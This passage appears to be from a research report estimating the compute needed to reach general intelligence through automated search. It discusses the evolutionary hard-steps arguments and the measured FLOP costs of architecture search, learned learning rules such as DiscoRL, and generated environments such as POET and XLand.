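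Erdil's stronger conclusion depends on when the wait for the last step began. If only apes could take that step, the wait was around ten million years, while a hard step in a successful history takes something like a billion. A wait that short has a probability of about 1%, so the step is unlikely to have been hard. But if many kinds of clever animal could have taken it at any time in the past few hundred million years, the wait was long, and apes were the lineage that eventually took it. Observers would then naturally find that the last hard step was recent. The timing therefore makes it very unlikely that there were several hard steps near the end, but there could still have been one.

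### Waiting for the planet

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, doubt that there were any hard steps. They examine the five most commonly proposed candidates: the origin of life, oxygen-releasing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. The gaps between these average 0.84 billion years and differ by a factor of only two or three, as the hard-steps model predicts. The main argument that each was improbable is that it happened only once.

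An innovation that seems to have evolved only once need not have been improbable. The first organisms to make it may take over the available niche or change the environment so that nothing else can repeat it. Other lineages may also have made the same innovation and died out. Mills and colleagues give the example of *Paulinella*, an amoeba that acquired photosynthetic structures 90 to 140 million years ago, independently of the ancestor of plants. Biologists know of only three such species, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If those three had lived and died out over half a billion years ago, nobody would know that photosynthetic structures had been acquired twice. Early nervous systems could also have evolved more than once, with the other lineages dying out, which would make their apparently single origin weaker evidence that they were unlikely to evolve.

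Mills and colleagues propose that humans appeared so late because each stage of evolution could begin only once conditions on Earth allowed it. Animals, for instance, could evolve only after the atmosphere had changed enough to support them. This answers Carter's argument, because he had seen no reason for our arrival to be delayed if intelligence were easy to evolve. They offer their explanation as a testable alternative to the hard-steps model and do not claim to have disproved that model.

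If they are right, the correction for luck may be close to zero. Engineers could also give their simulated world the right atmosphere from the start, but this would save little compute, because Cotra's estimate begins with the first nervous systems and most of the waiting came before them.

### How much luck could add

A longer run can make up for a success rate of one in a million, instead of a million separate runs. Erdil's upper figure for the correction draws on a remark by John Schulman (not the Shulman of Shulman and Bostrom) that picking the best of N parallel computations is much less useful than running a single computation N times as long. A long run keeps the steps it has already passed, while each new run starts from nothing. With two hard steps, ten separate runs multiply the chance of success by about ten, but one run ten times as long multiplies it by about a hundred.

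In general, a success rate of p calls for a run roughly (1/p)^(1/n) times as long. Erdil took the success rate from Hanson's model of "grabby" civilisations, meaning those that expand through space. Ahuja and Schmidt report its median as one such civilisation for every 10^20 planets, with about six hard steps and a plausible range of 3 to 12. If compute grows in proportion to the length of the run, Cotra's 10^41 FLOP becomes:

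| Hard steps | Success rate of 1 in 10^6 | Success rate of 1 in 10^20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^47 | 10^61 |
| 3 | 10^43 | 5 × 10^47 |
| 6 | 10^42 | 2 × 10^44 |
| 12 | 3 × 10^41 | 5 × 10^42 |

Ahuja and Schmidt summarise Erdil's correction as zero to six orders of magnitude, which gives a range of 10^41 to 10^47 FLOP. The three-step case above is slightly above that range, and Hanson's central case of six steps adds a little over three orders of magnitude.

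Applying Hanson's success rate to animal evolution probably overstates the correction. The rate covers everything from a lifeless planet to a civilisation that expands through space, so it includes any luck in the origin of life and leaves out civilisations that don't expand. Engineers could also copy a simulated world that had just passed a hard step and continue from there on many machines at once, which would make parallel runs almost as useful as a longer one. But they would have to recognise the step when it happened, and a subtle change in the wiring of a worm's nervous system might not seem important.

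But the correction could be larger than six orders of magnitude. Ahuja and Schmidt note that the figures depend heavily on Hanson's model, and our existence is compatible with a much lower success rate. If that rate were one in 10^1000, even six hard steps would require a run about 10^167 times as long. Evidence from other animals and from timing makes such extreme luck since the first nervous systems less plausible, but doesn't give a probability for it. If one accepts that evidence, zero to six orders of magnitude is a reasonable working range for the correction.

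Shulman and Bostrom also conclude, with qualifications, that the selection effect does not severely weaken the argument from evolution. They find that SIA strongly supports the premise that intelligence was not exceedingly hard to evolve, while SSA gives it mixed, perhaps moderate, support. If the premise were false, they add, evolving intelligence reliably could take many orders of magnitude more compute than they estimated from neuron counts.

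A step that was hard for evolution may still be easy for people. Shulman gives the examples of fire, supersonic flight and nuclear fission, which people achieved by planning but natural selection would struggle to produce. This helps the hand-designed route more than the automated one, because an outer loop that improves candidates by trial and selection could get stuck at the same step as evolution did.

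## Measured cost of learned architectures and learning algorithms

Researchers have run large outer loops on computers for about a decade, and many have published what hardware they used and for how long. Unlike the estimates from evolution, these records directly measure how much compute automated design takes. The problems were much smaller than general intelligence, such as sorting pictures into ten classes or playing old video games, and in nearly all of them people supplied the pictures or the games.

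### Searching for architectures

Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, trained one neural network, the *controller*, to design others. For each layer of a new image classifier, the controller output the size and number of filters (small pattern detectors that slide over the picture). The program then built the classifier and trained it on 45,000 pictures from CIFAR-10. The classifier's accuracy on 5,000 other pictures became the controller's reward, so the controller gradually learned to produce better designs.

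An automated search for classifier designs trained 12,800 classifiers, each for 50 passes through the training pictures. It ran on 800 GPUs at once for three to four weeks, according to the survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2018). The best classifier got 3.65% of the test pictures wrong, compared with 3.74% for a similar human design. Another human design had already reached an error rate of 3.46%, so the search roughly matched what experts could do by hand.

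Before leading AutoML-Zero, Esteban Real worked on a search that produced the first evolved image classifier to surpass hand-designed ones. The search in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2018) began with 100 random architectures. At each step, the program drew 25 of the current 100 at random, copied the most accurate with one small change, trained the copy, and discarded the oldest architecture. Discarding the oldest instead of the worst kept the search from settling too early on a few good designs. After 20,000 classifiers, the researchers enlarged the best 20 and trained them for 600 epochs instead of 25 to find the winner, AmoebaNet-A.

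A single run of that search took 450 GPUs about seven days. Real and colleagues ran evolution and two other search methods five times each to compare them. Before that, they tried five settings for evolution and eight for one of the other methods. Published compute figures for searches often leave out this kind of tuning, although someone attempting a new search would need compute for it too.

The compute needed for architecture search then fell quickly, largely because the shared weights described earlier let a program score many architectures after training one large network. *NSGA-Net* (2018) lists ENAS, an early search of this kind, at under 16 hours on one GPU. *Searching for A Robust Neural Architecture in Four GPU Hours* (2019) presented GDAS, one version of which found a classifier with a 2.82% error rate in under four GPU-hours. Zoph and Le's search took at least 400,000 GPU-hours,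 so GPU time fell by a factor of about 100,000 in three years.

A newer GPU, roughly four times faster, explains only a little of this reduction. More of it came from narrowing the search space, which gave the outer loop less to design. Zoph and Le's controller designed a whole network layer by layer, while GDAS designed small modules, or *cells*, which the program stacked in an arrangement that people had chosen.

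### Searching for learning algorithms

AutoML-Zero, the search that arrived at gradient descent from basic mathematical operations, left much more of the design to its outer loop. Each candidate was a short program with one part that set up its memory, one that made predictions and one that learned from examples. The search began with empty programs and changed their instructions at random. Almost all random programs in such a broad space are useless, so the search was feasible only because both the programs and the image tasks were tiny.

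VeLO, a later Google project, searched for an update rule at a much larger scale. It produced a *learned optimizer*, a neural network that uses how the error changes with each weight to compute how far to move that weight, in place of a hand-written rule such as Adam. The outer loop trained this network on many different learning problems. Goldie and colleagues estimate that such experiments take up to thousands of TPU-months (a TPU is Google's own AI chip), or centuries on a single chip. The learned optimizer replaces only one part of the learning algorithm.

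LPG, the learned rule with about 200,000 parameters, covers more of the algorithm. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al.) reports that LPG achieved "non-trivial performance" on Atari games even though it was trained only on toy environments. A search that uses little compute can therefore produce a rule that works on harder problems. The same researchers' later project, DiscoRL, included the harder problems in the search.

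### How DiscoRL found its rule

In DQN, people chose future reward as the quantity the network should estimate and wrote the formula for the target. In DiscoRL, the outer loop determines much of this. An agent's network outputs a probability for each action and a long list of extra numbers whose meaning the designers did not specify. A second network, the *meta-network*, takes the agent's outputs, actions and rewards as input and produces targets for all of the outputs. Gradient descent then moves the outputs towards those targets.

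The meta-network starts with random weights, so at first the agents learn nothing useful from it. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) trained a large population of agents, each in its own environment and all using the same meta-network. The program measured how well the agents performed, then worked backwards through their updates to calculate the *meta-gradient*, which is how each weight in the meta-network had affected the result. Adjusting the weights along the meta-gradient gave every agent a slightly better learning rule. According to Gaspard, new agents replaced old ones after 20 to 200 million steps, so the rule had to work for beginners as well as for experienced players.

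After the search, the extra numbers had come to carry information about events a moderate time ahead, such as large rewards and how undecided the agent would be about its later actions. Human-designed algorithms usually predict total future reward instead. Nobody had told the agents to predict these things, so this is better evidence of discovery than a high score alone.

Oh and colleagues discovered the first version of the rule, Disco57, through a search on 57 Atari games. They then used it to train new agents on two sets of tasks that the search had not included: ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and DMLab-30, a set of three-dimensional tasks. Adding both sets to the search produced a second rule, Disco103. They tested both rules on a survival game (Crafter), a dungeon game (NetHack) and a box-pushing puzzle (Sokoban). Across these benchmarks, they report that the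 rules beat or compete with the best existing algorithms. The Atari results are weaker evidence of generality than the others because the search had optimised the rule on those games, although the agents in the test were new.

The rule improved with the number, variety and complexity of environments and with total experience. It also worked for agents with many more parameters and much more data than those in the search. Researchers can reduce compute by searching with small agents if the resulting rule works on larger ones, but searching only in simple environments won't reduce it much if a good rule requires many varied, complex ones.

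Disco103 took 60 hours to train on 2,048 TPU cores, according to Gaspard. He also reports that Disco57 reached its best form after about 600 million steps per Atari game, or 34.2 billion in total. An ordinary agent in the published Atari tests trains for 200 million steps, so the whole search took as many steps as about 171 ordinary runs, or three per game. He warns that the two step counts may not measure the same thing, since one decision by the agent often lasts four frames of the game, so the ratio could be wrong by a factor of four. The ratio also omits the extra compute for the meta-gradient.

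Even so, hundreds of runs is far fewer than the million in the worked example for a search over learning algorithms. DiscoRL kept one rule and used the meta-gradient to improve it while the agents were still learning, rather than testing many separate rules from scratch. Cotra's genome anchor assumes this kind of saving. DiscoRL shows that gradients can improve a learning rule represented by a network, at least when the environments are games.

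### Disco103 with several agents

DiscoRL's environments each contained one learning agent. When several agents share an environment, each one's surroundings change as the others learn. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (Luo and Li, 2026) tested the released Disco103 rule under these conditions, mainly against MAPPO, a hand-designed algorithm for teams. On three simple multi-agent games with eight random starts each, Disco103 did worse than MAPPO in all 24 comparisons.

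Longer training changed the result on one task, in which agents navigate to their own targets. Disco103 was well behind MAPPO after about 131,000 steps, but after about a million its teams earned slightly more reward (1.83 against 1.74). They still reached all their targets only 68% of the time, compared with 95% for MAPPO's teams, apparently because the agents settled on compromises that left them near their targets.

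In Overcooked, a game about preparing soup together, MAPPO's agents did well with the partners they had trained with and badly with unfamiliar ones. Agents trained with the Disco103 rule scored 9.96 with unfamiliar partners, and MAPPO's scored 2.99. However, training had made both worse at cooperating with such partners. MAPPO's score fell by 9.81 during training, and Luo and Li report that Disco103's change was 6.43 better, so its score fell by about 3.4.

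These mixed results matter for the automated route because an open-ended world would probably contain many learning agents. Disco103 keeps some of its value in such a world, but a search that included other learners from the start might need compute for every one of them.

### Comparing ways to run the outer loop

DiscoRL used a lot of compute on one kind of search, while *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* compares several kinds on smaller tasks. The researchers trained three of the five learned algorithms on either Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, or MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. They then tested the finished algorithms on these tasks and on unfamiliar ones, including other simulated robots.

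The basic method, *black-box learning*, trains a neural network to serve as the rule. *Distillation* then trains a second network to imitate the first on artificial inputs. The second network can be the same size or have layers half as wide. *Symbolic distillation* replaces the network with a formula, and in the remaining method a language model proposes rules as code. Goldie and colleagues rated the methods as follows, without converting their costs to FLOP:

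| Method | Experience needed | Search time | Speed of finished rule | Copes with complex rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box learning | high | slow | slow | best |
| Distillation, same size | no extra | slow | slow | good |
| Distillation, smaller | no extra | medium | medium | good |
| Symbolic distillation | no extra | medium to slow | fast | badly |
| Language model proposals | low | fast | fast | moderately |

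"No extra" means no experience beyond what black-box learning already used to produce the network being imitated. Distilling into a network of the same size sometimes made a rule transfer better to new tasks. LPG, for example, transferred better on average from simple grid worlds to MinAtar after distillation, although the uncertainty was large. This improvement takes little compute because the second network learns without playing any games.

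Distillation did not help when the original rule performed badly. On Ant, a simple learned optimizer that saw only weights, gradients and their recent averages failed to learn, and so did the rules distilled from it. Distillation also did badly with a version of OPEN that has a memory, because that version operates over a whole training run, while its imitations were trained on sequences of at most 100 steps.

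Formulas worked worst for complex rules. When the researchers tried to turn OPEN into a formula, the search returned something close to a constant. They did not try this for rules with memory, such as LPG, which has 19 inputs. A formula that included those inputs from 20 steps would have 380 variables. Lion shows that a search can find a useful short formula, but these results suggest that this becomes much harder as the rule has more inputs.

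Black-box learning was therefore the only method that handled both many inputs and long training runs. It also needed the most experience. The version of OPEN with a memory did very well on its training games but transferred less well than an Adam-like rule proposed by a language model. On this evidence, the method best suited to finding a complicated new learning algorithm is also the one whose need for experience is hardest to reduce.

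### Converting hardware time to FLOP

To compare these searches with the earlier estimates, we multiply the number of processors by the running time and the speed of each processor. In the table below, we assume that processors reach 30% of their peak speed. The assumed peaks are 4 × 10^12 FLOP/s for the K40 and K80 GPUs, 1.1 × 10^13 for the GTX 1080 Ti, 1.5 × 10^13 for the V100, 2.8 × 10^13 for the A5000, and 6 × 10^13 for a TPUv3 core. For VeLO, we assume that each TPU chip has two such cores.

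| Search | Hardware and time | FLOP/s per processor at 30% | Total FLOP | Equivalent number of ordinary training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le | 800 K80s, 21 to 28 days | 1.2 × 10^12 | 2 × 10^21 | about 1,000 |
| AmoebaNet | 450 K40s, 7 days | 1.2 × 10^12 | 3 × 10^20 | about 250 |
| ENAS | one 1080 Ti, under 16 hours | 3.3 × 10^12 | 2 × 10^17 | less than 1 |
| GDAS | one V100, under 4 hours | 4.5 × 10^12 | 6 × 10^16 | less than 1 |
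| VeLO | each 1,000 TPU-months | 3.6 × 10^13 | 10^23 | depends on the task |
| DiscoRL | 2,048 TPUv3 cores, 60 hours | 1.8 × 10^13 | 8 × 10^21 | about 170, for Disco57 |
| GREMLIN | 616 A5000-hours | 8.4 × 10^12 | 2 × 10^19 | 56 |

The totals could easily be wrong by a factor of three, because few of these projects reported how busy their processors were. GREMLIN's total is probably too high, since its networks were very small and its GPU-hours include time spent waiting and copying files.

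For the architecture searches, an ordinary run in the last column means training a full-sized classifier for 600 epochs. AmoebaNet's search trained 20,000 candidates for 25 epochs each, a total of 500,000 epochs, or 833 times as many. The candidates were smaller than the final network and needed about a third of the compute per epoch, which reduces the ratio to about 250. Dividing the search's total compute by this ratio gives about 1.3 × 10^18 FLOP for one full run. By this estimate, the ENAS and GDAS searches used less compute than fully training one such classifier.

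The last column compares steps instead of FLOP for DiscoRL and GREMLIN. GREMLIN's search took 224.8 million steps, and each agent in Gaspard's tests trained for 4 million.

All these searches used little compute compared with the earlier estimates. DiscoRL used 8 × 10^21 FLOP, which is less than 1% of Cotra's central estimate for one human lifetime of learning. Her genome anchor is about 400 billion times larger than DiscoRL's total. Nobody has yet tested an outer loop on learners that need anywhere near as much compute as a human lifetime of learning.

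### When a search pays for itself

A search costs its compute once, but people can use the result many times. The number of later uses needed to recover the cost is:

break-even uses = search cost ÷ compute saved per use

Suppose a search uses as much compute as 171 ordinary runs, as Disco57's did by step count, and the learned rule needs half as many steps as the best hand-designed rule to reach the same score. If each step took the same compute, the learned rule would have to be used 342 times to save as much compute as the search used. But a rule that is itself a neural network may take longer to run than a formula. If each step takes 20% more compute, a run uses 0.5 × 1.2 = 60% of the usual amount, so the saving falls from 50% to 40% and the number of uses needed rises to about 430. If the rule needed only 10% fewer steps, each run would use 0.9 × 1.2 = 108% of the usual amount, and the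 rule would never make up for the compute used in the search.

Failed searches also use compute. If only one search in five finds a rule with the 40% saving, the number of uses needed rises to more than 2,000. A large laboratory might reach that number, but an independent researcher almost certainly would not.

A learned rule makes up for the compute used to find it much sooner if it transfers to larger learners. Disco103's search used an estimated 8 × 10^21 FLOP. If the rule saved 40% on later runs of 10^19 FLOP each, it would take 2,000 runs to save that much compute. On a single run of 10^24 FLOP, a 1% saving would be enough. The report that DiscoRL's rule works on larger agents therefore matters more than the exact amount of compute its search used. A small search whose result still worked at the scale of general intelligence would add almost nothing to the total compute.

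The break-even calculation is less helpful for the first generally intelligent system, because the project needs enough compute for the entire search before anyone can use the result. A search that would save a lot of compute over a thousand uses may still be too large for the project to run.

### What people had already put into the search space

The searches in the table also needed little compute partly because their designers had already supplied much of what they would otherwise have had to find. Byrnes made this point about the search that found temporal-difference learning. By his count, it chose at most 104 bits, in a space that was built to include existing algorithms.

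A similar count is possible for AmoebaNet. Each of its two types of cell has five combining steps, and each step picks two inputs and applies one of eight operations to each. Each input has two to six possible sources, depending on the step. That gives (2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6)^2 × 8^10, or about 6 × 10^14 possible cells, so specifying one takes 49 bits. Specifying both takes 98 bits, close to Byrnes's figure. People supplied the list of operations, the way the cells stack, the training rule and the labelled pictures.

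*Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (2017) compared a learned search with random sampling in the search space it introduced, using equal compute for both. The best architecture from the learned search was just over one percentage point better on CIFAR-10 than the best from random sampling. That is a real improvement on a test where the best systems got only a few percent wrong, but the small gap also means that people had designed a space that already contained many good classifiers. An outer loop would have a much harder job in a space of mostly useless designs.

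The objection applies less to AutoML-Zero, which had to assemble its learning rule from basic operations, and it applies differently to DiscoRL. DiscoRL's rule is a network with many adjustable weights, so 100 bits would not be enough to describe it, and people did not list its possible predictions in advance. But its designers decided that an agent would have action probabilities and a list of predictions, and that it would learn by moving both towards targets by gradient descent. In Gaspard's setup, the agents using Disco103 also rely on Adam and on a store of past experience from which they relearn. A learning algorithm that works on some other principle is outside the space that DiscoRL searched.

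Defenders of automated search can fairly reply that existing human knowledge requires no further compute to obtain. AmoebaNet-A beat human designs made from similar parts, so the last 100 bits were worth finding. The measured compute is a reasonable guide for a hybrid project, but it is closer to a lower bound for an AI-GA that starts with much less, because it covers only finishing a design that people had mostly completed.

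### From games to general intelligence

If a search took as much compute as 171 runs, as DiscoRL's did, and each run used a human lifetime of compute (10^24 FLOP), the search would take about 2 × 10^26 FLOP. Cotra's factor of 1,000 for less efficient learning raises this to 2 × 10^29. Both figures are far below the genome anchor's 3 × 10^33, but they come from the most optimistic extrapolation that the measurements allow, which is doubtful for several reasons.

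An Atari agent gets frequent feedback because it collects points throughout a game, so a better learning rule soon raises its score. For slower kinds of learning, such as learning a profession, a meta-gradient would have to trace the rule's effect through a far longer chain of updates. DiscoRL already needed special engineering to manage the compute and memory that its meta-gradients used.

A high average score on Atari shows that a learning rule trains good Atari players, but results under unfamiliar conditions are uneven. In Gaspard's tests with small networks, Disco103 averaged about twice DQN's score on Qbert but only a sixth of it on Breakout. A general learner would need to do well across a much wider range of conditions than these tests cover.

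The published record is also biased, because researchers are more likely to write up a search that found something, and those who succeed often describe only the final run. The ratio of 171 does not include failed attempts.

The compute required could also fall. Architecture search came to need thousands of times fewer FLOP within about three years of Zoph and Le's result, once researchers knew that it worked and looked for shortcuts. The compute needed to learn update rules may fall in the same way.

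The number of environments may matter more than any of the factors above. DiscoRL used about three ordinary runs per game, and its rule kept improving as the researchers added games. If a general learning algorithm required a million different environments at three lifetimes each, the search would take 3 × 10^30 FLOP even if every learner were as efficient as a person. People would also have to make those environments or use more compute to search for them.

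## Measured cost of generated learning environments

DiscoRL's rule kept improving as its designers added games, but people had made all of them. In the fully automated approach, a program would also have to make the environments. Clune expected this to be the hardest of the three parts, largely because nobody knows how to score the environments such a program makes.

The obvious way to score an environment is by how intelligent agents become after training in it. Researchers would first have to define and measure intelligence, and the measure would give no signal for early learners, like an IQ test given to bacteria. Clune worried even more that the signal could be misleading. Someone who funded only devices that heated food slightly faster than earlier ones would not have arrived at the microwave oven, which came from work on radar. An outer loop that rewards small gains in measured intelligence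 could get stuck in the same way.

Competition between agents, as when a Go program plays against itself, avoids part of this problem. But the game never changes, and Clune pointed out that no amount of Go will teach a program to drive or write poetry.

He tentatively suggested rewarding an environment if it meets two conditions. Agents from earlier environments should learn it faster than untrained agents do, which rules out arbitrary puzzles unrelated to other tasks. Those earlier agents should also make progress in it, which rules out tasks that are too easy or too hard. A few trials with an existing agent roughly measure its difficulty, but the comparison with untrained agents takes an extra training run for every environment. Builders of environment generators have relied mainly on the difficulty check.

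### POET's obstacle courses

*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that creates two-dimensional obstacle courses and trains simulated two-legged walkers to cross them. Clune was one of the paper's two senior authors. A neural network with about 2,800 weights controls each walker. The walker earns reward for moving forward and loses 100 points if it falls. It solves a course by reaching the end with a score of at least 230.

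POET starts with flat ground and one untrained walker, then repeats three operations:

1. It copies courses whose walkers score at least 200 and alters the copies at random, for instance by making the gaps wider or the stumps higher. It keeps a new course only if the walker that comes with it scores between 50 and 300, and it gives priority to courses unlike the earlier ones. Once there are 20 active courses, each new one replaces the oldest.
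2. It trains every walker on its own course with evolution strategies, trying 512 variants of the network at each step.
3. At intervals, it tries the walkers on one another's courses. If a visitor does better than the current walker, a copy of the visitor takes over.

These transfers sometimes helped in ways nobody had planned. In one run, the walker on flat ground learned to shuffle on its knees. A copy of it moved to a new course with small stumps, where it kept stumbling and eventually learned to stand up. POET then transferred the upright walker back to the flat course. With further training it scored 349 there, while the kneeling walker scored 309 after the same amount of training.

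Each POET run lasted up to 25,200 rounds and took about 10 days on 256 processor cores, or about 61,000 core-hours. If a core does 10^10 useful FLOP/s, that is about 2 × 10^18 FLOP. Training 20 walkers with 512 variants each per round takes up to 258 million attempts at a course over a run. POET also considered replacing a course's walker with one from another course about 19,000 times per run. If each time involved one training step for 19 walkers from other courses, testing these transfers took another 185 million attempts, and so used a large part of the compute.

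One decision by a walker's network takes about 5,500 operations, so even if every attempt lasted the full 2,000 steps, the networks used only roughly 0.2% of the total compute. The rest went to simulating the bodies and the ground, and to software overhead. In the cost formula, E was therefore far larger than L, the reverse of what Cotra expected for large learners.

### Whether POET's search was necessary

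Wang and colleagues ran three kinds of control experiment to test whether simpler training would have done as well. In the first, they trained new walkers directly on difficult courses that POET had created and solved. The best score from five attempts was 17.9 on a course with wide gaps, 39.6 on one with rough hills and 13.6 on one with high stumps. Many walkers learned to stop in front of an obstacle because standing still avoided the penalty for falling.

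The second control made the course harder step by step, from flat ground towards the target. It often solved the easiest class of target but failed on the two harder classes. The third control ran POET without transfers and solved no courses in the hardest class.

Wang and colleagues took the target courses from those POET had already solved, which favours POET in the comparison because it never had to solve a course chosen in advance. They also gave the step-by-step control only as much training as POET had used on the target's line of ancestors. That is a fair way to compare curricula, but an estimate of the compute POET needs has to include the other lines too, because nobody could tell beforehand which would succeed.

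POET's walkers were also specialists, with different networks suited to different courses, and none of them had learned how to learn. POET used the same training algorithm throughout, so it automated only one of Clune's three parts.

### When the new courses run out

The original program described a course by a few numbers, such as the range of gap widths and the roughness of the ground, so it could never produce features those numbers didn't cover, such as a door or a swimming pool. In *Enhanced POET*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2020) measured how long the program kept producing anything new. They counted the courses that were neither too easy nor too hard for every walker trained so far and that some walker eventually solved. The count stopped rising after about 20,000 rounds.

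In the enhanced version, a small neural network sets the height of the ground at each point. This network can grow during the search, so it can in principle produce any landscape. The program also needed a new measure of novelty because it could no longer compare gap widths. It ranks all the walkers by their scores on a course and treats the course as new if the ranking is unusual. For example, a walker that holds one leg high ranks last on flat ground but first on a course with tall stumps. On the old courses, the program needed 82% more training steps with this general measure than with the hand-designed one to reach the same variety. A stricter rule for transfers saved about 20%.

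The enhanced program was still producing new solvable courses after 60,000 rounds, although more slowly after about 30,000. A run with 40 active courses took 12 days on 750 cores, or 216,000 core-hours (roughly 8 × 10^18 FLOP). The researchers attribute the slowdown to harder courses taking longer to solve, but they expect the total number of courses to level off eventually because a two-legged body can cross only so many kinds of ground. More compute alone would not have extended the original POET's search, but a richer description of the ground kept the search going at least three times as long.

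### Generating any kind of environment

Clune wanted a way to describe environments that could represent every possible learning environment, a property he called "Darwin Complete". His candidate was a neural network that generates the learner's experience directly. In *Generative Teaching Networks* (2019), Such, Rawal and colleagues tested this idea mainly on images. A generator network produces artificial training pictures. A new learner trains on them for a few steps and is then tested on real pictures. Meta-gradients, which DiscoRL also used later, are then used to adjust the generator.

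Networks learned to recognize handwritten digits faster from the generated pictures than from real ones, although the generated pictures did not look realistic. For CIFAR-10, training the generator took eight hours on one GPU, or about 10^17 FLOP if the GPU reached 30% of its peak. In architecture search, short training runs on the generated pictures predicted the ranking of the more promising half of the candidates about as well as runs on real pictures that took nine times as much compute.

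This is much weaker evidence about worlds for agents, because the only such test was CartPole, a simple task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. The method also needs a target, in this case a set of real labelled pictures, so Clune's question about how to score an open-ended generator remains open. Clune also acknowledged that searching such a broad space might become intractable, and suggested restricting it to worlds with realistic physics.

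### XLand

DeepMind chose a narrower space for XLand, a generator of small three-dimensional worlds with ramps, movable objects and up to three players (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021, *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*). XLand combines simple relations into goals, such as "hold a purple sphere while near a yellow one". Hide-and-seek can be expressed this way too, since one player's goal is to see a second player, whose goal is not to be seen.

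Most random tasks are useless to a given agent, so a filter tests each task first. The agent and a player that acts at random each try the task ten times. The task goes into training if the agent rarely scores highly, the agent usually beats the random player, and the random player does badly. Each attempt lasts 900 steps, so testing one task takes 18,000 steps. The system trains several agents at once and copies the filter settings of the more successful ones with small changes, so it searches for good tasks as well as good agents.

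In one comparison, training without the filter reduced the score on the agent's weaker tasks by about 65%. Agents trained with neither the filter nor a reward that encouraged early exploration learned nothing useful.

After five generations of training, the best agent earned some reward on every test task that a person could solve, though a single moment of success was enough to count. On tasks written by people, the agent averaged 585 points out of 900. It could play hide-and-seek and capture the flag without having trained on either. In a world with no ramp to the upper floor, it threw objects around until a slab landed against the ledge, froze the slab in place and walked up. The researchers could not tell whether it had been looking for a way up or throwing things because nothing else worked.

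Each agent trained on eight TPUv3s at about 50,000 steps per second. At the speeds assumed earlier for these chips, that is 3 × 10^9 to 6 × 10^9 FLOP per step, depending on whether "TPUv3" means a core or a two-core chip. Some agents trained for 20 billion steps, which is about 85 years of game time at XLand's 7.5 steps per second. If all five generations had eight agents that trained this long, the project would have used 2 × 10^21 to 5 × 10^21 FLOP, somewhat less than DiscoRL's search.

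### The Adaptive Agent

An XLand agent could improve on a new task with 100 million further training steps. This took half an hour of computer time but corresponds to about five months of play. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023) wanted an agent that would adapt within minutes without changing its weights.

The team extended XLand with rules that turn objects into other objects. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might turn into a purple cube when they come near each other. The agent often can't see the rule and has to discover it by experiment. During training it gets one to six attempts at each task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. The world resets between attempts, but the agent's memory does not, so it can use what it learned in earlier attempts. Ordinary training across many such tasks is the outer loop, and it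 turns the agent's use of its memory into a learning algorithm. The team designed the architecture and the training rule, but the agent learned how to learn new tasks by training in the generated environments.

As with XLand, the team filtered out tasks that were too easy or too hard. It also tried keeping an archive of the tasks on which the agent seemed to have the most room to improve. The agent adapted better with a larger network, a longer memory and a richer set of tasks. On unfamiliar tasks that people had written, it improved about as quickly as trained human players.

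This is the best evidence here that generated environments can produce a general way of learning instead of a set of fixed skills. But the test tasks used the same kinds of objects, controls and rules as the training tasks. Hoppmann and Scholz note that meta-learning usually assumes related tasks that share a form of observation. An unfamiliar combination of rules in XLand is therefore much closer to the training tasks than chemistry or a spoken language would be. The training tasks also lasted at most four minutes, so they gave little practice at learning that takes a person months.

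The extended XLand has more than 10^40 possible tasks, but this number is a poor measure of how varied they are. Choosing one of 10^40 tasks takes about 133 bits, only slightly more than the 98 bits that specify AmoebaNet's two cells. In both cases, the program chose from options described in a language that people had designed.

### Environments from language models and video

A programming language can describe far more environments than a list of obstacle sizes can, but almost all random programs are useless. Language models can write useful ones because they have learned from code and descriptions that people wrote. In OMNI-EPIC, a 2024 system that Clune helped to develop, a language model proposes a task for a simulated robot, such as crossing a moving bridge, and writes the code for the world and the reward. A language model also judges whether the task is interestingly different from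 earlier ones. The system then trains an agent on the task and adds the result to an archive that guides later proposals.

This is a practical way to score environments, since the model has learned much of what people find interesting. But that knowledge comes from human culture, so the system belongs with the hybrids. It can probably keep producing new tasks much longer than POET could. Those tasks may lead towards general intelligence, or they may mostly rearrange ideas that are already common in the training data.

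The same approach can produce tasks for language models themselves. In Absolute Zero, a method from 2025, a model writes short programming puzzles and then tries to solve them, and a computer runs the code to check the answers. The model gets no reward for proposing a puzzle that it always or never solves. For other puzzles, the reward is higher the less often the model solves them. This is similar to POET's test of difficulty. The model's scores on standard mathematics and coding tests rose during this training without any human-written puzzles, but the model had already learned from a huge amount of human text and code.

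Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, is a *world model*, a neural network that generates the next picture of a scene in response to the user's actions. From a text description, it produces a world that a user can explore at 24 frames per second and that stays consistent for a few minutes. Nobody has to program the physics, but the network had to learn from video how the world looks and moves. A few minutes is also far too short for testing slow kinds of learning.

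### The cost of one step

We can compare these environments by compute per step, which is the useful speed of the hardware divided by the number of steps per second. Craftax-Classic, a 2024 rewrite of the survival game Crafter, is a good example of a simulator that runs on GPUs. An agent can train on it for a billion steps in under an hour on one GPU. Google DeepMind's announcement of Genie 3 gave a frame rate but not the hardware, so the last row assumes that one world keeps one modern chip busy.

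| Environment | Speed | Assumed useful FLOP/s | FLOP per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| POET's obstacle courses | up to 4,000 steps per second per core | 10^10 | at least 3 × 10^6 |
| Craftax-Classic | at least 280,000 steps per second on one GPU | 5 × 10^12 | up to 2 × 10^7 |
| XLand | 50,000 steps per second on eight TPUv3s | 1.4 × 10^14 to 2.9 × 10^14 | 3 × 10^9 to 6 × 10^9 |
| Genie 3 | 24 frames per second | 3 × 10^14 | 10^13 |

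The first three rows include the compute for training the agent, so they overstate the compute the environment needs. The last row covers only the environment. An environment written by a language model has no typical compute per step, because the code might describe anything from a card game to a detailed physical simulation.

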